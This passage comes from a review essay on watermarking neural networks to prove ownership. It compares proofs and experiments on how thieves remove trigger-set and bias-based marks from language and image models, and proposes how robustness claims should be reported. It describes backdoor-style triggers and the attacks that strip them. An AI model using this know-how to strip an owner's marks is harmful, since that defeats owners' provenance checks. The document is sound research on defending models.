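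The assumption about the thief's knowledge is false for many models. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so an owner has to add them. The thief therefore knows that every original bias was zero and can set them back to zero. *OpenMarkX* (2025) likewise calls the added biases easy to find and remove.

### What the experiments add

Christ and colleagues tested the mark on two open language models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. The models wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. On OPT-1.3B, when ε was 0.5 or more, the detector recognised at least 80% of the marked responses that had at least 20 distinct tokens.

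They then simulated a thief by adding random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B. Another language model graded the text from 0 to 100, with unmarked text averaging about 60. When the noise was as strong as the mark, the detection rate stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong as the mark, the quality score fell to zero at ε = 1, but the detector still recognised at least half of the responses there. Noise five times as strong often prevented detection, but it also made the text so repetitive that its quality score was close to zero.

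These results agree with the theory, but random noise is about the least informed attack that the proof covers. The guarantee is also weak for short texts. Christ and colleagues give the chance of missing a marked text with T distinct tokens as at most about e^(−ε⁴T). With ε = 0.3 and T = 100, this is

e^(−0.0081 × 100) ≈ 44%.

Bringing it down to 1% would take about 570 distinct tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100. The full bound is even weaker because it also depends on how predictable the text is. The paper acknowledges that realistic settings "somewhat dampened" the strong trade-off in the theory.

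Gloaguen and colleagues later tested a thief the proof does not cover. They added the biases to Llama-2-7B, marked the model and ran the same fine-tuning tests on it as on KGW-D, the mark that favours words from secret lists. The table again shows how many of 100 texts the detector recognised at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Fine-tuning | On general web text | On mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
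| LoRA, 500 steps | 94 | 98 |
| LoRA, 2,500 steps | 62 | 95 |
| All weights, 500 steps | 24 | 67 |
| All weights, 2,500 steps | 23 | 51 |

The LoRA results bear on the gap in the informal argument. LoRA did not alter the marked biases, so the fall from 98 to 62 came from changes elsewhere in the model. A standard measure of fluency showed no loss of quality. The results do not contradict the theorem, which covers only changes to the biases, but they show that this restriction matters in practice.

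The mark did well against some ordinary changes. Storing the model at lower precision had almost no effect on it. Bakshi and colleagues compared it with other marks after training the models to follow instructions and found it the strongest, although detection fell for all of them.

### Proofs and limits from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a proof for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. If no gradient is longer than G and the learning rates of all the training steps add up to at most S, fine-tuning moves the weights by at most GS. The mark remains detectable if

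L × G × S < Δ/2,

where Δ is the gap between the detector's average scores for marked and unmarked models, and L limits how quickly the score can change as the weights move. This connects distance to a training budget. But the proof gives no values for L or G, so an owner cannot use it alone to calculate how much training the mark will withstand. The paper claims protection only against moderate fine-tuning that does not target the detector.

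*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* calls its signature-based watermark provably robust, but only against a thief who can query the model without having its weights.

*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) defines a much larger class of thieves. The thief may change the model's inputs, weights and even architecture, but lacks the key and must work in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The thief wins by closely imitating the unmarked model's word choices. Polynomial time can be enough to train a new model, so a proof still has to limit the thief's data or knowledge. Christ and colleagues make a similar point about their own proof, citing a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues that a sufficiently strong adversary can remove any watermark from a language model.

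*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) asks how hard it is to determine whether anyone could remove a trigger-set mark. The thief has unlimited time but must build a network no larger than a stated size. The new network must give exactly the same outputs as the marked one throughout a defined region of normal use, and a different output on at least one trigger. The usefulness requirement is stricter than in most threat models, but the removal requirement is much weaker, since an owner can usually tolerate many missed triggers.

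Wurm proved that, if the weights have limited precision, the question belongs to the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains problems of the form "does something exist that works in every case?" A program that checks whether two networks behave identically can show that one attempt at removal failed, but not that every other attempt would fail. He concludes that claims about a model's origin rest on "a Σ₂ᴾ assumption". That goes further than his proof, which doesn't show that the problem is among the hardest in the class. Even if it were, a particular mark could still be easy to remove.

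Under his definition, a thief can remove the watermark whenever he is allowed to enlarge the network slightly. The definition describes normal inputs by a set of linear inequalities, and every trigger violates at least one of them. In a standard network, the thief can measure that violation and add it to the output using about one extra neuron per layer. The addition is zero for normal inputs but changes the output for the trigger. For real photographs, nobody can write down inequalities that separate normal inputs from triggers, so a thief has to rely on imperfect filters.

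## Why studies of the same watermark disagree

Proofs cover only narrow classes of thieves, so most evidence on whether watermarks survive comes from experiments, and their results often conflict. The entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues and the abstract-image trigger set of Adi and colleagues have each survived in some studies and failed in others. The results differ partly because researchers gave the thief different knowledge and resources, and partly because they differed in how strongly they embedded the mark, how they ran the attack and what they counted as removal.

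### The entangled watermark

In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues designed a watermark so that a thief who extracts the model would also copy it while copying the task. The owner adds a small pattern to pictures of one class and labels them as a similar class. An extra term in the training loss makes the network represent these trigger pictures much as it represents ordinary ones.

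Later researchers describe the claim in different ways. Lee and colleagues take it to be about extraction, as the title suggests, while Lukas and colleagues list the scheme among those claimed to withstand any removal attack. A successful attack on the weights would refute only the broader claim.

| Study and attack | What the thief had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues, extraction into an untrained network of the same design | All the training pictures, unlabelled | Survives on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
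| Lukas and colleagues, extraction into an untrained network of another design | The same pictures | Removed on CIFAR-10, survives on ImageNet |
| Lukas and colleagues, transfer learning | The same pictures and a pretrained network | Removed on both |
| Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning without knowing the scheme | 5,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and some from CIFAR-100 | 15.54% of triggers worked before, 4.57% after |
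| Lu and colleagues, Neural Dehydration | 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures | 100% before, none after |
| Lu and colleagues, Neural Dehydration | No pictures | 100% before, about 1% after |

The three extraction results support only a narrow claim, that the mark resists extraction if the thief trains a new network of the same design from scratch. But on CIFAR-10, it failed when Lukas and colleagues changed only the design, which a thief can do without more data or knowledge of the scheme.

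The studies also started with marks of very different strength. Lee and colleagues used the original code and got a weak mark before any attack, on TinyImageNet (about 60% of triggers worked) and CIFAR-100 (63%) as well as on CIFAR-10. They write that these levels match what Jia and colleagues had reported. Lu and colleagues followed the original specifications with help from later replications, and all their triggers worked on all three of their datasets. Because their mark was intact to begin with, their result is better evidence that a thief can remove it.

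A watermark that is weak to begin with can also make an ineffective attack look successful. Lee and colleagues count pruning as successful against the entangled mark on CIFAR-10 because fewer than 80% of the triggers worked afterwards, but that share had risen slightly, from 15.54% to 17.81%. Their study counts ordinary pruning as successful against seven marks, three of which were entangled marks that were already below 80% before pruning. After extraction on CIFAR-10, 52.02% of the triggers worked, more than three times the share in the original model, so the low starting figure may reflect that particular model more than the scheme.

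### The abstract-image trigger set

Adi and colleagues found in 2018 that their watermark survived fine-tuning almost intact, even when the thief had plenty of images. Later results vary more.

| Study and attack | What the thief had | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues, extraction | All the training pictures, unlabelled | Removed |
| Lukas and colleagues, extraction | 1.7 million pictures from Open Images | Survives |
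| Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning without knowing the scheme | 5,000 test pictures and some from CIFAR-100 | 60% of triggers still work |
| Lee and colleagues, extraction without knowing the scheme | The same | 24% still work |
| Lu and colleagues, Neural Dehydration | 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures | About 13% still work |
| Lu and colleagues, Neural Dehydration | 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 pictures | About 31% still work |

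The studies agree that the mark survived when the thief had no in-distribution pictures. This happened in both such tests, although one thief had 850 times as many pictures as the other and the attacks were quite different. Neural Dehydration with CIFAR-100 pictures also cut the model's accuracy from 93.9% to 80.4%, so the attack also failed Lu and colleagues' standard for usefulness. An owner whose training pictures are hard to imitate has some reason to trust this mark, at least for a classifier like these.

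In-distribution pictures did not guarantee success, because the result also depended on the choice of attack. Lee and colleagues' thief had 5,000 of them, compared with 1,000 for the other thief, but fine-tuning left far more of the triggers working.

### The same attack in two studies

Two studies can disagree even when they report using the same attack on the same watermark. In 2026, *SEW* ran Neural Dehydration on several older schemes, again on CIFAR-10. The two papers share two authors, and *SEW* reports using the default settings of the published attack code. Each cell in the table below gives the model's accuracy before and after the attack, then the share of triggers that still worked.

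| Scheme | Lu and colleagues | *SEW* |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 94.0% to 93.3%; none | 93.1% to 92.6%; 5% |
| Abstract images | 93.9% to 86.0%; 13% | 92.5% to 92.4%; 15% |
| Exp | 92.9% to 88.2%; 7% | 92.9% to 92.0%; 89% |
| Mark | 94.0% to 88.5%; 9% | 92.8% to 92.3%; 93% |

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about Exp and Mark. For the abstract images, the attack weakened the mark about equally in both studies, but it lowered accuracy by 7.9 points in one and about a tenth of a point in the other. The earlier study used ResNet-18 and *SEW* used VGG16, which may fully explain the disagreement. The amount of data could also explain it, but *SEW* does not report how many pictures its thief had. *SEW* attributes Exp's survival to the way that scheme weights the network during embedding, but this is doubtful because the mark did not survive in the earlier study, where the scheme had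 the same design.

Changing only the attack also reverses the conclusion. *SEW* tried two other attacks that reconstruct triggers, called MOTH and FeatureRE. After MOTH, 21% of the entangled triggers and 76% of the abstract-image triggers still worked. After FeatureRE, 95% and 97% did. A paper that tested only FeatureRE could have reported both watermarks as robust.

### Different rules for success

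Researchers also disagree about when an attack has succeeded. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues derived thresholds from unmarked models of 15.04% for the abstract images and 5.18% for the entangled mark. Lu and colleagues got 14.25% and 4.5% from their own models. Lee and colleagues found it hard to set a minimum but used 80% in their summary.

For usefulness, Lee and colleagues share the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues, which differs from the 90% rule of Lu and colleagues.

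Applying all three rules to the same CIFAR-10 results shows how much the conclusions depend on the choice of rule. The thresholds come from different networks, so a careful owner would re-estimate them, but most of these results are not close to the thresholds.

| Result | Rule of Lukas and colleagues | Rule of Lee and colleagues, at 80% | Rule of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images after fine-tuning by Lee and colleagues: 60% work | Mark survives | Removed | Mark survives |
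| Abstract images after extraction by Lee and colleagues: 24% work | Mark survives | Removed | Mark survives |
| Entangled after pruning by Lee and colleagues: 17.81% work | Mark survives | Removed | Mark survives |
| Abstract images after Neural Dehydration with 1,000 pictures: 13% work, 7.9 points lost | Model not useful | Model not useful | Removed |
| Entangled after Neural Dehydration with 1,000 pictures: none work, 0.7 points lost | Removed | Removed | Removed |

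Only the last result gets the same verdict from everyone.

The 80% threshold is hard to defend as a test of whether an owner can recognise a copy. If the triggers behave independently, an unmarked ten-class model would match 24 or more of 100 random labels about once in 25,000 tries, and would almost never match 60. The high threshold makes more sense for an owner who follows Adi and colleagues' formal rule, which tolerates few misses.

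Both limits on usefulness are reasonable, but for different purposes. If the original model is 93.9% accurate, a surrogate passes the 90% rule with accuracy above 84.5%, but needs 88.9% to pass the five-point rule. The surrogate was 86.0% accurate, so it passes the first and fails the second. In a side test where the thief already knew whether the triggers shared a label, it was 85.1% accurate, with the same results. The two rules coincide for a model that is 50% accurate, and below that the 90% rule is stricter.

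Lu and colleagues justify their looser limit by the small amount of data their thief had. That is fair from the thief's side, since the extraction attacks they tried with the same number of pictures gave models less than 50% accurate, and a thief might be glad of 86.0%. From the owner's side, however, the surrogate misclassifies 14.0% of pictures instead of 6.1%, and customers who need accuracy would probably notice. Readers can apply the limit that suits them if a paper reports both the remaining triggers and the accuracy.

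Even a small difference between thresholds can change the verdict on whether a watermark survived. In *SEW*, an average of 14.67% of the abstract-image triggers and 4.67% of the entangled triggers still worked after Neural Dehydration. Both averages are below the thresholds of Lukas and colleagues and above those of Lu and colleagues. *SEW* reports the percentages without setting its own threshold, which is probably better than giving a verdict, since the entangled figure varied by about 4.5 points between runs.

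### How much papers leave unstated

For seven of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues examined, the designers did not specify whether robustness covered extraction. Lee and colleagues looked instead at which attacks each scheme's designers had tried. Of the six attacks they listed, four hide the owner's mark and two let the thief claim the model. Those two are piracy, in which the thief plants their own trigger set, and ambiguity, in which the thief finds inputs that already give the answers the thief wants.

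| Attack | Schemes whose designers tried it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8 |
| Pruning | 8 |
| Piracy | 4 |
| Ambiguity | 4 |
| Screening out the owner's queries | 3 |
| Extraction | 1 |

That makes 28 of 66 possible tests. Designers tried five attacks on the entangled mark, two on the abstract-image mark, and none on the scheme called Mark. According to the study's text, nobody had tested extraction, but its table lists Jia and colleagues as having done so, and the title of their paper suggests that the table is right. According to Lee and colleagues, all six attacks already existed when each scheme appeared, so the designers could have tried them.

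*SEW* starts from the observation that inputs resembling a trigger often set off the mark too, which helps a thief reconstruct the trigger. The owner therefore also trains the model on noisy versions of the triggers with their correct labels, so that only inputs very close to the real trigger work. After attacks with Neural Dehydration, MOTH and FeatureRE, at least 97% of the triggers still worked on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 8% without the extra training.

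The threat model in *SEW* specifies the thief's access to the weights and awareness of the mark, and it excludes extraction, but it does not specify whether the thief knows the scheme. One later test considers a thief who knows the scheme and adds noise to incoming queries to disrupt the triggers. At the strongest noise level reported, only 15% of the triggers worked, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 92.97% to 62.56%. The test is useful but covers only one response, and a thief who had read the paper might try others. *SEW* describes attacks on the weights as needing little data and training but sets no limit on either, and its threat model does not mention pretrained networks.

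Other papers from 2025 and 2026 fill some of these gaps and leave others.

| Assumption | A paper that states it | A paper that is less clear |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mark | *SEW*: the thief knows | *CTCC*: the threat model does not specify |
| Knowledge of the scheme | Riaño and colleagues: the whole method, but not the key | *SEW*: considered in one test, absent from the threat model |
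| Data | Yao and colleagues: the original training data | *SEW*: no amount |
| Computing | Gloaguen and colleagues: up to 2,500 training steps | Yao and colleagues: "limited" |
| Other models | *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*: none as good as the stolen one | *SEW*: no mention of pretrained networks |

Every assumption has been stated specifically by at least one team, so it is hard to excuse the gaps by saying that the assumptions are too vague to write down.

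### What a complete claim states

Lukas and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both give advice on testing. Together with the conflicts above, it suggests that a robustness claim should state:

- the kind of model and dataset, and how much of the mark was readable before any attack;
- whether the thief has the weights or only answers to queries, and what the thief knows about the mark, the scheme and its settings;
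- the number and source of the thief's examples, and how many have correct labels;
- the thief's computing, as a share of the cost of training an unmarked model;
- any pretrained, unmarked or differently marked models the thief may use;
- the decision threshold, its false-alarm rate and how the researchers estimated it;
- the loss of quality at which a surrogate stops being useful;
- the attacks tried, the range of settings for each, and the attacks left out.

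The dataset belongs on the list because Lukas and colleagues found that robustness on CIFAR-10 did not imply robustness on ImageNet, or vice versa. They also recommend checking accuracy class by class, because embedding the entangled mark or the Content mark sometimes made a model forget one class entirely. Forgetting one of ImageNet's thousand classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a five-point limit on accuracy loss would not catch it.

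With invented numbers, a complete claim for a ten-class image model might read:

The watermarked model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and all 100 of its triggers worked before the attack. The thief had the model's weights and knew the watermarking scheme, but not its key or settings. The thief had no other copy of the model and used at most 5,000 unlabelled in-distribution pictures, one public ImageNet network and 25% of the original training time. After each of the 12 listed attacks and settings, at least 28 triggers still worked in every surrogate that lost no more than five points of accuracy. The chance of a false match with 28 working triggers is below one in a million.

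The sentence is clumsy, and a table would work as well, but readers can tell from it that the claim doesn't cover a thief with 20,000 pictures and that a thirteenth attack might still succeed.

Researchers could object that nobody can test every combination. Three levels of knowledge, four amounts of data, three computing budgets and three sets of other models already make

3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 thieves.

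If each thief tried all 29 methods that Lukas and colleagues surveyed, evaluating one watermark on one dataset would take 3,132 tests, even without varying the settings.

Most of those tests are unnecessary because a mark that withstands a stronger thief also withstands a weaker one. Researchers can concentrate on the strongest thieves that the owner worries about. There may be several, since a thief with many pictures and one with a good pretrained network have different advantages.

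This shortcut works only if researchers also let the strong thief use the weak thief's attacks. Lee and colleagues' informed attack sometimes did worse than the uninformed one, and Neural Dehydration removed the Frontier Stitching watermark with 2% of the training data but failed with a third of it. Testing only the most elaborate attack with the most data would have missed both removals.

The objection is also about testing, but most of the gaps are in reporting. A team that tested a single thief can describe that thief without running another experiment. *SEW* could fill its largest gap by stating how many pictures its attacks used, a number the researchers had to choose before running the attacks.
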